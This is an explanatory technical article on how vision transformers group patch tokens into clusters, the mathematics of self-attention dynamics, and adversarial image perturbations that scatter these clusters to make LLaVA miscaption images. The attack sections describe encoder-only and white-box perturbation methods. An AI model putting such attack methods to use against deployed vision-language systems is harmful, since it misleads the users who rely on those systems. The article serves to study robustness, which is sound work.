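# Clusters of Visual Tokens in Vision Transformers and Attacks That Disrupt Them

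## Patch tokens, clusters and adversarial perturbations

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and computes one vector, called a token, for each patch. Many systems that caption images, answer questions about them or outline objects in them use these tokens as input. Tokens from the same object or region tend to lie close together and form clusters. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make such a system fail. Some work by pushing tokens away from the centres of their clusters.

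In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA a photograph of a dog lying on the ground. LLaVA is an openly released vision-language model, a language model that receives an image as tokens and answers in text. It captioned the photograph "a dog laying on the ground". After they altered the pixels slightly, the caption became "a person holding a cellphone".

### From pixels to a caption

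LLaVA's vision encoder, the part that turns pixels into tokens, is CLIP ViT-L/14. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. "ViT-L" means a large vision transformer, and 14 is the patch width in pixels. If the dog photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels, 16 patches fit along each side, for a total of 256. The vision transformer was introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which also gives the general formula for the number of patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches of side $P$, yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches.

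Each patch begins as 588 raw numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position in the grid. (When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left the position vectors out of a smaller model, its accuracy on one ImageNet test fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%.) The network also adds one extra vector at the start of the sequence, the class token, which belongs to no patch and comes to summarise the whole image.

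These 257 vectors then pass through 24 layers. The hyperparameter table in the CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), gives each layer 16 attention heads, which are 16 copies of the same operation running side by side with different learned weights. The operation is self-attention. Write $t_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters a head, after a rescaling step. Three learned matrices turn $t_i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the head's output for token $i$ is

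$$o_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}.$$

Here $j$ and $m$ run over all 257 tokens, and $D_h$ is the number of entries in a query or key, which is 1,024/16 = 64 in this encoder. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$ stops these products from growing with $D_h$. Exponentiating and normalizing them gives positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$, so $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values of all tokens. The layer joins the 16 outputs, maps them back to 1,024 numbers and adds the result to the token's old vector.

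If a patch on the dog's ear gives heavy weight to other patches on the head, its token takes in a blend of their values. A small two-layer network then transforms each token separately, so only self-attention carries information between patches.

The encoder outputs 256 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each. A projector then maps each token to a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. Liu, Li and colleagues built the original LLaVA from CLIP and a language model called Vicuna, with a single learned matrix as the projector (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). LLaVA-1.5, which most later experiments use, has a two-layer network as its projector and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, which produce 576 tokens, according to the model details in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Some newer models merge neighbouring tokens before the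 language model receives them.

The last stage is ordinary text generation. According to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), LLaVA joins the projected visual tokens and the tokens of the user's prompt into one input, and the language model generates the caption one token at a time, based on that input and the text so far.

Liu and colleagues first trained LLaVA's projector alone, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and the language model together. They never changed the CLIP encoder, which matters a good deal for attacks because anyone can download the same encoder that LLaVA uses.

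### Why vision-language models take the patch tokens

A classifier gives one answer per image, so a single summary vector is enough. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attached their classifier to the class token, but found that averaging the patch tokens worked about as well after they adjusted the learning rate. CLIP also uses the class token. It scores a match by the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the caption's vector, and does not use the patch tokens directly in that score.

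*GalLoP* (2024) describes CLIP's patch tokens after the last layer as poor in quality, because only the class token receives a training signal. Yet Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, note that CLIP's intermediate features keep the spatial structure of the image, even though CLIP learned to match text only with whole images. Liu and colleagues scored 90.92% on ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions, with tokens from just before the last layer, against 89.96% with the last layer's tokens. They guessed that the last layer focuses more on global properties of the image. A gap of under one point is weak evidence for that guess, but it fits the account in *GalLoP*.

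Other encoders do train their patch tokens. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trained a vision transformer on images without captions, using one loss on the class token and another on the patch tokens. The patch loss trains the network to predict, for patches hidden from it, the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself that receives those patches. Spatial structure is therefore partly a training target for DINOv2's tokens, rather than only a by-product as it is for CLIP's.

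The class token alone carries far too little information to describe a scene. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, retrained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch with only the class token as visual input. On a test where the model must say whether one object is to the left or right of another, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 44.2%, with chance at 50%. On "on" versus "under", it fell from 76.2% to 54.4%. Using only the class token also cuts the visual input from 576 vectors to one, so the drop could come from losing local detail or simply from having fewer vectors. Either way, LLaVA's language model relies on the patch tokens to place objects, so an attacker who wants to spoil a description has good reason to target them.

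### Finding a token cluster

A token cluster is a group of patch tokens from one image that lie closer to each other than to the image's other tokens. Its centre is the mean of its tokens. In the dog photograph, one cluster might cover the fur and another the ground. The encoder does not label these groups, so a researcher has to recover them with an algorithm.

The usual choice is k-means. It starts from $k$ provisional centres, assigns every token to the nearest one, replaces each centre with the mean of the tokens assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. No round can increase the quantity

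$$S = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert t_i - \mu_c \rVert^2,$$

where $t_i$ now stands for a finished patch token and $\mu_c$ for the mean of cluster $c$. The inner sum is the within-cluster scatter of cluster $c$: the squared distances from its tokens to their own current mean, added up.

There is a catch. K-means returns $k$ clusters whatever it receives, random points included, so the mere existence of clusters in its output proves nothing. Nor can $S$ tell the researcher which $k$ to use, since the lowest attainable $S$ shrinks as $k$ grows and reaches zero when every token has a cluster to itself. The silhouette coefficient deals with this. For token $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other tokens in its own cluster, and let $b_i$ be its mean distance to the tokens of the nearest other cluster. Then

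$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

A token at mean distance 2 from the other tokens in its own cluster and 8 from those in the nearest other cluster has a silhouette of 0.75. A value near zero means that the token lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative value means that it would fit better in another cluster. The researcher runs k-means for a range of $k$, averages $s_i$ over all tokens for each $k$ and keeps the $k$ with the highest average. Wang and colleagues chose $k$ this way for each image. When they coloured the patches of some example photographs by cluster, patches of the same object or region mostly shared a colour.

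K-means works best on compact, roundish groups. If the ground in the photograph passes slowly from sunlight into shadow, its tokens may form a long band whose ends lie far apart, and k-means will tend to cut the band in the middle. Spectral clustering can keep it whole because it uses the matrix $W$ of pairwise similarities, in which $W_{ij}$ is a non-negative measure of how alike tokens $i$ and $j$ are. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of $W$. The method computes the eigenvectors of $L = D - W$ for the $k$ smallest eigenvalues, takes the $i$-th entries of those eigenvectors as new coordinates for token $i$, and runs k-means on the new coordinates. Tokens linked by a chain of close neighbours end up near each other in these coordinates, even if the ends of the chain have little in common. If the tokens formed $k$ internally connected groups with no similarity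 between groups, $L$ would have exactly $k$ zero eigenvalues, so the number of eigenvalues near zero also suggests a value for $k$.

Clustering results depend on the layer, the distance measure and the algorithm, so two researchers can find different clusters in the same photograph without either making a mistake.

Much of the literature on geometry and robustness concerns clusters of whole images, where each point is an image and each cluster collects the images of one class, such as dogs. Whole images can also form clusters without class labels. Oquab and colleagues ran k-means on one vector per image, over a large pool of web images, to find pictures similar to those in smaller hand-picked collections. An attack on a classifier moves the single point for a dog photograph out of the region of dogs. That doesn't show whether the 256 tokens inside the photograph still form a group for fur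 and a group for ground. A finding about class clusters may suggest a hypothesis about token clusters, but it isn't evidence for that hypothesis.

### Perturbations and the attacker's access

An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a clean image $x$, producing $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single colour value, so $\max_p |\delta_p| \le \epsilon$, where $p$ runs over all the colour values in the image. These values usually run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 4/255 lets each one change by at most four steps. Such a change is hard to see, but a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Wang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, and *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 2/255 and 4/255.

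The standard way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent. It computes how the attacker's objective changes with each colour value and moves each value a small step in the direction that helps the attack. It then pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid range. The attacks on vision-language models typically repeat these steps 100 to 1,000 times.

The attacker's choice of objective depends on which parts of the system they can access. With white-box access, they have every weight and can backpropagate from the caption through the language model, projector and encoder. They can then directly lower the probability of the correct caption, but they need a correct caption to do this, and the resulting perturbation tends to work only on the task it was computed for. Mei and colleagues found that, at a perturbation size of 4/255, white-box attacks on captioning did little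 harm to question answering, and vice versa.

In an encoder-only attack, which papers call gray-box, the attacker has access to the vision encoder and computes the perturbation without the language model. The objective can use only the encoder's output, so the perturbation doesn't depend on any particular question. The objective might measure how far the patch tokens move from their clean positions, and the attack of Wang and colleagues also measures how far they move from the centres of their original clusters.

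A black-box attacker has no access to the target's weights. They either estimate gradients from the target's outputs or compute the perturbation on a substitute encoder and hope it transfers to the target, which usually takes a larger budget. The same image, perturbed using CLIP, is an encoder-only attack on LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, but a black-box attack on a model with a different encoder.

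### Measuring the damage

CIDEr scores a caption against several human-written captions of the same image. It counts shared words and phrases of up to four words and gives more weight to ones that are rare across the dataset, so a match on "cellphone" adds more to the score than a match on "on the". Strong captioning systems score above 100 on the scale that papers commonly use, so the score is not a percentage. Mei and colleagues score captions with CIDEr and answers to questions by their accuracy against human answers, and report the relative fall in each score under attack. A drop in CIDEr from 120 to 6 would be a 95% degradation.

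CLIP score needs no human captions. It is the cosine between CLIP's vectors for an image and a caption, multiplied by 100. Wang and colleagues compute it between the clean photograph and the caption the model gave for the attacked one, so CLIP never processes the perturbed image. LLaVA averaged 31.94 on clean images and 31.65 after tiny random noise, which shows that a perturbation has little effect when its direction hasn't been computed. The lowest average in their comparison was 16.76, so the practical floor is well above zero. CLIP itself scored 49.0%, no better than chance, on Li and colleagues' left-or-right test, so a caption that puts a dog on the wrong side of a ball should score almost as high as a correct one.

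Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model's answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues had people judge the answers, and counted an attack as successful whenever the description did not fit the facts. By that rule, tiny random noise succeeded on 8.9% of captions and 13.3% of detailed questions with Otter, another vision-language model. Otter would presumably have made most of those mistakes without the noise, so a success rate means little without the model's ordinary error rate for comparison.

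### Cause or accompaniment

None of these scores involves the clusters. They record that the caption went wrong, and a separate measurement has to establish what happened to the tokens. That measurement is easy to misread. Suppose a cluster of $n$ tokens had its centre at $\mu$ in the clean image, and the same tokens, now at $t_i'$, have the mean $\mu'$ after the attack. Then

$$\sum_{i} \lVert t_i' - \mu \rVert^2 = \sum_{i} \lVert t_i' - \mu' \rVert^2 + n \lVert \mu' - \mu \rVert^2.$$

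The left side is the distance from the old centre. The sum on the right is the within-cluster scatter after the attack, and the last term is the displacement of the whole cluster. A perturbation could shift every dog token by the same amount, into a region where cellphone tokens usually lie. The distance from the old centre would grow and the caption would change, but the cluster would still be intact.

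Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that breaking up the clusters causes the language model to fail. They argue that related tokens carry information about each other, and that once an attack breaks this relation, the language model can no longer use the information neighbouring patches share. But a perturbation strong enough to overwrite what each token encodes will probably scatter the clusters too, and the language model might fail only because the individual tokens now carry the wrong content. Both explanations predict scattered tokens and a wrong caption. Distinguishing them would require an experiment that scatters a cluster without changing its tokens' content, or one that changes the content while keeping the cluster intact.

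## Why self-attention groups tokens

Self-attention averages tokens, giving the best matches the most weight. If similar tokens match well, repeating this over many layers should draw them into clusters. The averaging should also cancel some of their random noise. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) found both effects in the same layers of trained networks and suggested that grouping helps make vision transformers robust. Mathematicians have since derived the grouping from a simplified self-attention equation.

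### Noise and clusters in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues estimated the number of clusters without running k-means. They computed the matrix of dot products $S_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$ between the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ after a given layer, then counted the eigenvalues of $S$ above a small threshold. Suppose six identical fur tokens and four identical ground tokens all have length 1, and the fur tokens are at right angles to the ground tokens. Then $S$ has a six-by-six and a four-by-four block of ones, with zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 6, 4 and eight zeros, so the two eigenvalues above the threshold match the two clusters.

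Zhou and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and to FAN-S, a network of their own design. After each layer they measured the normalised size of the resulting features. In both networks this size fell steeply over the middle layers, and the number of significant eigenvalues fell along with it. The pattern was somewhat clearer in FAN-S.

They compared these networks with ResNet-50, a convolutional network that has no self-attention and computes each feature from a small neighbourhood. In ResNet-50, the noise shrank where the network lowers its resolution but levelled off across the ordinary convolution blocks, and it shrank less overall than in the transformers. They plotted no eigenvalue count for ResNet-50, so the comparison does not show whether its features form groups.

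The eigenvalue count is also an imperfect measure of clustering, because it measures how many independent directions the tokens occupy to a significant degree. If a hundred tokens are spread evenly round a circle, $S$ has exactly two significant eigenvalues, although there are no clusters. A few tight clusters produce a low count, but so does a network that is losing detail. The example images in the paper do support clustering, since the patches gathered into recognisable regions when Zhou and colleagues ran spectral clustering on the tokens of FAN-S.

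A second limitation is that the input, by their description, was noise alone rather than a noisy photograph. The falling curve shows that the network damps an input with no structure, but it does not directly show that the fur tokens in a noisy picture of a dog keep their content.

### Keys as provisional cluster centres

To explain why the two curves fall together, Zhou and colleagues turned to the information bottleneck. This is a way of describing good compression. Let $X$ be a noisy input, $X'$ the clean signal behind it and $Z$ the network's representation. The mutual information $I(A, B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. The information bottleneck chooses $Z$ to minimise

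$$I(X, Z) - I(Z, X'),$$

so that $Z$ keeps as little as possible of the noisy input and as much as possible of the clean signal. Applied to clustering, the method replaces each data point with a soft assignment to a few clusters. It alternates two steps, much as k-means does, except that a point can belong partly to several clusters.

Under their assumptions, point $x_i$ belongs to the cluster with centre $\mu_c$ in proportion to

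$$\exp\left[-(\mu_c - x_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_c - x_i)\right],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of a cluster, which describes its spread. (They also carry a factor for the cluster's size and spread, which they later absorb into the value matrix.) Each centre then moves to a weighted sum of the points assigned to it. Now multiply out the exponent. It contains $\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$, which they assume to be equal for all centres, and $x_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i$, which is the same for every cluster. Both cancel when the assignments of a point are scaled to sum to one. What remains is

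$$\frac{\exp\left(2\, \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(2\, \mu_{c'}^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i\right)}.$$

This has the form of an attention weight. If the keys are the current cluster centres and the queries are the vectors $\Sigma^{-1} x_i$, one self-attention layer looks like one round of soft clustering, and a stack of layers looks like many rounds.

Zhou and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but they make several: the noise is small and Gaussian, each cluster is approximately Gaussian, all clusters share the covariance $\Sigma$, and there are as many centres as tokens. The biggest assumption is that the keys are cluster centres. Training optimizes the key matrix for classification, and that objective doesn't require the keys to be cluster centres.

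The derivation also has a gap between its last two lines. In the clustering update that Zhou and colleagues derive, the weights of each data point sum to one across the clusters, because the point is divided among them. In the matrix formula for self-attention that they conclude with, the weights behind each output sum to one across the tokens being averaged. I(X, Z) may still be a useful way to think about what attention layers do, but the argument shows only that self-attention resembles soft k-means, not that the two are identical.

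### FAN on corrupted images

The fully attentional network (FAN) is meant to strengthen this grouping. An ordinary vision transformer follows self-attention with an MLP, a small network that transforms each token separately. FAN adds a second kind of attention at this stage, across channels. A channel is one fixed position in every token's vector, such as the 200th number. FAN rescales each channel according to how its pattern across the image compares with the average pattern, which should let it turn down channels that carry mostly noise.

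Zhou and colleagues tested the design on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. The networks below each have 22 to 29 million weights. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer with a stronger training recipe, Swin-T restricts self-attention to local windows, and ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network.

| Network | Self-attention | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Share of accuracy kept |
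| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | none | 79.0% | 50.6% | 64.1% |
| Swin-T | within windows | 81.3% | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| DeiT-S | whole image | 79.9% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | none | 82.1% | 59.1% | 71.9% |
| FAN-S-ViT | whole image, plus channels | 82.9% | 64.5% | 77.8% |

FAN's large lead is weak evidence about token clusters. Channel attention does not group tokens directly, and reweighting channels also helps networks without self-attention. When Zhou and colleagues added squeeze-and-excitation, an older channel-reweighting module, to ResNet-50, its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 43.9% to 50.1%. In FAN, the older module did about as well as their first version of channel attention, at 62.0% against 61.7%. For comparisons with other published networks, they also added a convolution inside the MLP. Some of the gain may well come from better grouping, but these experiments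 don't measure how much.

ConvNeXt-T fits the argument less well, because it has no self-attention but classified more corrupted images correctly than DeiT-S. Zhou and colleagues reply that DeiT-S keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy with 24% fewer weights, but that share is only 0.8 percentage points larger. For the larger ConvNeXt-B, they report 61.7% on corrupted images in one table and 63.6% in another, one below and one above the 62.7% they give for DeiT-B. Swin-T has self-attention but trails ConvNeXt-T by nearly four points. They suggest that Swin-T's windows prevent grouping across the whole image, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the result. So this kind of robustness does not require self-attention, and windowed self-attention is not enough to produce it.

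The FAN results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues claimed the best ImageNet-C score among supervised networks. In their experiments, more training data mattered about as much as design. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22K dataset raised their biggest hybrid's score on corrupted images from 68.3% to 73.6%. CLIP's encoder has no channel attention, so encoder-only attacks on LLaVA target plain self-attention.

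### From a correlation to a cause

Even if clusters form in the layers where noise shrinks, the grouping may not cause the damping. A simpler possibility is that averaging in self-attention produces both. Let $m$ tokens carry the same content plus independent errors, each of variance $\sigma^2$. If self-attention averages them with equal weights, the error in the average has variance $\sigma^2/m$. All $m$ tokens also receive nearly the same average, so they move closer together. The two curves would then fall together, as Zhou and colleagues observed, even though neither effect caused the other. To separate the explanations, they would have had to change how strongly tokens group while leaving the averaging alone, or the reverse, and they did neither.

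The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so results on noise don't carry over to attacks. An attacker can choose a perturbation that gives all $m$ tokens the same error $e$, and the average then contains $e$ in full, however large $m$ is. The attacker can also change the weights of the average by changing the queries and keys. Zhou and colleagues place adversarial examples outside the scope of their study. Some of the corruptions they use are severe, but none were computed to defeat the network.

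### Tokens as particles on a sphere

A mathematical model can at least show what self-attention does when nothing else interferes. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token as a particle and depth as time. Every token $x_i$ is a vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, so it sits on the surface of a sphere. This stands in for the rescaling that real networks apply to tokens. In the basic version, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and the tokens move according to

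$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\, x_j\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_k}}, \qquad P_x\, y = y - (x \cdot y)\, x.$$

The sum is the weighted average of ordinary self-attention. The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the component of that average along $x_i$, so the token stays on the sphere as it moves. The number $\beta$ sets the sharpness of attention. At $\beta = 0$ a token averages all tokens equally, and at large $\beta$ it gives nearly all its weight to itself and its closest neighbours. In a real network, the size of the learned query and key matrices controls this sharpness.

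By the main clustering theorem, all tokens converge to a single point as time goes to infinity, for almost every starting arrangement. This holds for any number of tokens $n \ge 2$, any sharpness $\beta \ge 0$ and any dimension $d \ge 3$. The exceptions have probability zero and include two tokens at exactly opposite points, which never move. Geshkovski and colleagues, who credit the theorem in this generality to other mathematicians, give proofs on a circle ($d = 2$) only for $\beta \le 1$ and for $\beta$ above a multiple of $n^2$, leaving the range between open.

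The tokens collapse together because their motion never decreases the sum of $e^{\beta x_i \cdot x_j}$ over all pairs of tokens. This sum grows as tokens move closer and is largest when they all coincide. The tokens must settle at an arrangement where the gradient of the sum is zero. In three or more dimensions, at every such arrangement except the one where all tokens coincide, some small movement would increase the sum. Tokens that start at random almost never settle at one of these other arrangements.

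The tokens approach their common point exponentially fast under a further condition, which is that they all start on one side of the sphere, within an open hemisphere. This holds for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. Random tokens meet the condition with probability one when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. CLIP ViT-L/14 has enough dimensions, with 1,024 for 257 tokens, but its tokens are far from random. The guaranteed rate also shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows, so convergence may still be slow when $\beta$ is large.

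### Two tokens on a circle

The smallest case makes the effect of distance plain. Put two tokens on a circle with an angle $\varphi$ between them. Each gives the other the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta \cos\varphi}}{e^{\beta} + e^{\beta \cos\varphi}}$$

and keeps $1 - w$ for itself. The average that token 1 receives is $(1-w)x_1 + w x_2$. After the projection, $w(x_2 - \cos\varphi\, x_1)$ is left, and the length of this vector is $w \sin\varphi$. Token 2 moves towards token 1 at the same speed, so the gap closes at the rate $2w\sin\varphi$.

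With $\beta = 5$ and an angle of 20 degrees, $w$ is 0.43 and the gap closes at about 0.29 radians per unit time. At 120 degrees, $w$ is 0.00055 and the gap closes at about 0.001 radians per unit time, some 300 times slower. The attraction is strongest at around 30 degrees and weakens quickly at larger angles.

At these rates, a pair that starts 20 degrees apart closes to one degree in about 3 units of time. A pair that starts 120 degrees apart takes about 210 units to reach 20 degrees, and it spends over nine tenths of that time more than 90 degrees apart. If one unit of time stands for one layer, as in the usual step-by-step version of such models, the 24 layers of CLIP's encoder would narrow the 120-degree gap by little more than one degree. This conversion is rough because the size of the learned value matrices changes the pace.

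The same numbers apply to two tight clusters of equal size. With $m$ tokens in each, attention within clusters and attention between them both grow by a factor of $m$, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Nearby tokens merge into groups early, and distant groups then barely affect each other.

Tokens merge because they start close together, and nothing in the equation represents objects. The patches of a dog therefore form one cluster only if the trained weights have already given them similar vectors.

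### Long-lived clusters

For a network of finite depth, the slow phase matters more than the final collapse. In simulations on the circle, Geshkovski and colleagues saw tokens settle into two clusters at $\beta = 4$ and three at $\beta = 9$, and stay there for a while. Such a state is called metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but is not the final state. Once the clusters are far apart, moving one slightly barely changes the total of pairwise exponentials, so the gradient that moves the tokens is close to zero.

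*Cluster formation for weakly interacting kinetic Langevin dynamics* (2025) includes token clusters in a broad family of such systems, from galaxies to molecules. The paper's closest comparison is a model of opinion dynamics in which people move only towards opinions near their own.

In 2023, Geshkovski and colleagues posed the existence of these states as an open problem. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, describe two partial answers that followed. The first proof starts from tokens that are already nearly clustered and shows that they tighten, then stay in place for an exponentially long time. The second starts from tokens spread almost evenly over the sphere and shows that they gather into loose clusters, but these are not tight enough for the first proof to apply. For tokens on a circle, *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field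 transformer models* (2024) reaches equally spaced clusters, but it assumes the last step, from the first clear unevenness to the finished clusters. Simulations support this assumption.

Karagodin and colleagues also simulated 200 tokens on a circle with $\beta = 64$. By time 150 the tokens had formed seven clusters, which hardly moved until at least time 500 and then merged one after another. The time the tokens take to collapse to a single point grows at least exponentially in a multiple of $\sqrt{\beta}$. The simulation used causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Language models work this way, but vision encoders such as CLIP's do not.

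In very high dimensions, separate clusters may not merge at all. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) report in *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention*, from their earlier work on attracting tokens, that attention between well-separated clusters vanishes when the numbers of tokens and dimensions grow together. This is compatible with the single-point theorem, because the theorem fixes the number of tokens and then lets time run to infinity, whereas their result lets the number of tokens go to infinity first. A real encoder has a few hundred tokens and a few dozen layers, so neither limit describes it exactly, but both suggest that several clusters should survive to the last layer if attention is sharp.

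### MLPs, changing weights and repulsion

The particle model is much simpler than a vision transformer. It has no MLPs, uses the same weights at every depth, and has only one attention head, whereas CLIP ViT-L/14 has 16 per layer. It also returns each token to the sphere after every movement. Vision transformers such as CLIP's do not, so their token vectors can grow longer from layer to layer.

Some evidence suggests that tokens still group when the omitted parts are present. Geshkovski and colleagues ran a paragraph from Wikipedia through ALBERT, a trained language model that has MLPs and several heads but reuses the same weights in every layer. The cosines between its tokens moved towards 1 over the 24 layers, and further still when they ran it for 48. But ALBERT's repeated weights match the mathematical model's assumption, so the test doesn't cover transformers whose weights differ between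 layers. One paragraph in one language model is also weak evidence about images.

The number of lasting clusters depends on whether tokens can change length. *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) had earlier examined tokens that are free to leave the sphere. With an identity value matrix, such tokens move outwards. After dividing out this growth, almost every starting arrangement ends at the corners of a polytope, a many-sided solid with far fewer corners than there are tokens. Several clusters can therefore last forever, whereas tokens on the sphere would collapse into one. As the tokens lengthen, their dot products grow and attention sharpens, so tokens at different corners stop influencing each other.

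*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham et al., 2025) shows when tokens approach each other for a wider range of weights, again without rescaling. Let $W$ be the matrix that combines queries and keys, so that the score between two tokens is $x_i^\top W x_j$, and let $A = W(V^\top)^{-1}$. If $A$ is symmetric and positive definite, the distances between tokens, measured with $A$, never shrink. If it is negative definite, they never grow. The identity matrices of the particle model fall under the first case. In that case, tokens form groups by heading in a few shared directions, even though the plain distances between them do not shrink. K-means on unscaled tokens could therefore miss clusters that comparing cosines would find.

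Pham and colleagues also trained a 24-layer language model with its weights constrained to fit the theory. In the later layers, its tokens still moved in groups along similar paths, even though the model included MLPs and rescaling. The model performed worse when the researchers instead imposed the conditions under which tokens shrink towards zero.

Weights that change from layer to layer are harder to analyze. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, allow all three matrices to vary with depth. They prove that tokens under causal attention end in two clusters at opposite points of the sphere, along the direction that the value matrix stretches most. The result requires a symmetric value matrix whose largest eigenvalue stays positive and whose eigenvectors stay fixed even as the eigenvalues change, along with a mild further condition.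 Fixing the eigenvectors is a strong restriction, because a trained network can learn new directions in every layer. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a ball on a hill. If the hilltop stays still, the ball rolls down one side or the other, but if the hilltop moves back and forth quickly enough, the ball can stay trapped in between. Their model, too, has no MLPs.

The sign of the value matrix matters most. Gao and colleagues replaced the identity matrix with its negative, so that each token still gives most weight to similar tokens but moves away from them. On a circle, weak repulsion leaves the tokens evenly spaced. Stronger repulsion makes them swing back and forth between layers, and in some settings their motion becomes chaotic. Karagodin and colleagues found that some heads in the trained ALBERT model also have value matrices whose leading eigenvalue is negative. Matching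 by similarity therefore does not guarantee grouping. A real layer adds up heads that may attract and heads that may repel, so their combined effect has to be measured.

### Small and large displacements

With those reservations, the particle model shows more precisely what an attack on clusters would have to do. If a perturbation pushes two neighbouring tokens slightly apart, $w$ is close to one half because the gap is small, so the gap closes at a rate roughly equal to its own size and soon disappears. If the perturbation instead turns both tokens by the same angle in the same direction, the gap between them does not change, and neither token is pulled back towards its old position. In terms of the earlier formula for distances from the old centre, the model removes within-cluster scatter but does not change the displacement of the whole cluster.

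A large enough push can move a single token from one cluster to another. Suppose a tight fur cluster sits at 0 degrees on the circle and an equally large ground cluster at 90, with $\beta = 5$ as before. If an attacker moves one fur token to 30 degrees, the fur cluster pulls on it 3.6 times as hard as the ground cluster, and the token returns. At 60 degrees the ratio reverses, and later layers carry the token into the ground cluster, where it takes on the ground's content. The attacker therefore has to push the token past 45 degrees, halfway between the two centres, or self-attention will undo the attack. In a trained encoder, with its many heads and MLPs, the dividing line could lie almost anywhere and may differ between tokens.

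## How pretrained encoders mark patches of the same object

Self-attention pulls two patches of a dog together only if the trained weights already give them similar vectors. Whether trained encoders do this for each object separately has to be tested by experiment. Cognitive scientists use the term "object binding" for grouping an object's features into a whole. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* by testing whether two tokens alone are enough to tell if their patches lie on the same object.

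### The same-object probe

Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the tokens of a frozen encoder. Each probe took two tokens $x$ and $y$ from the same layer and output the probability that their patches belong to the same object. The correct answers came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with the objects outlined.

The simplest probe is linear and adds up one score per token:

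$$\sigma(w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b).$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This form can't represent whether two tokens belong to the same object. Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a ball, every dog token has $w \cdot x = p$, and every ball token has $w \cdot x = q$. Two dog tokens score $2p$, two ball tokens score $2q$, and a mixed pair scores $p + q$, halfway between them. If both same-object pairs score above the threshold, the mixed pair does too.

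The quadratic probe multiplies the tokens instead:

$$\sigma(x^\top W y + b),$$

where $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix, so the order of the two tokens doesn't matter. Suppose one entry of each token is +1 on the dog and −1 on the ball. The product of the two entries is +1 for two dog tokens or two ball tokens and −1 for a mixed pair, so this single entry solves the task. An attention score has the same form, so a signal that the quadratic probe can pick up is also in a form that self-attention could use.

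In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe beat all the alternatives from the middle layers onward. One alternative kept only the diagonal of $W$, so it could compare each entry of one token only with the same entry of the other. It did better than the linear probe but worse than the full quadratic one, which suggests that the signal lies in combinations of entries. Another sorted each token into an object class, such as "car", and compared the classes. It also did worse than the quadratic probe, so the tokens probably carry more than class, although this probe was trained on classification rather than on pairs.

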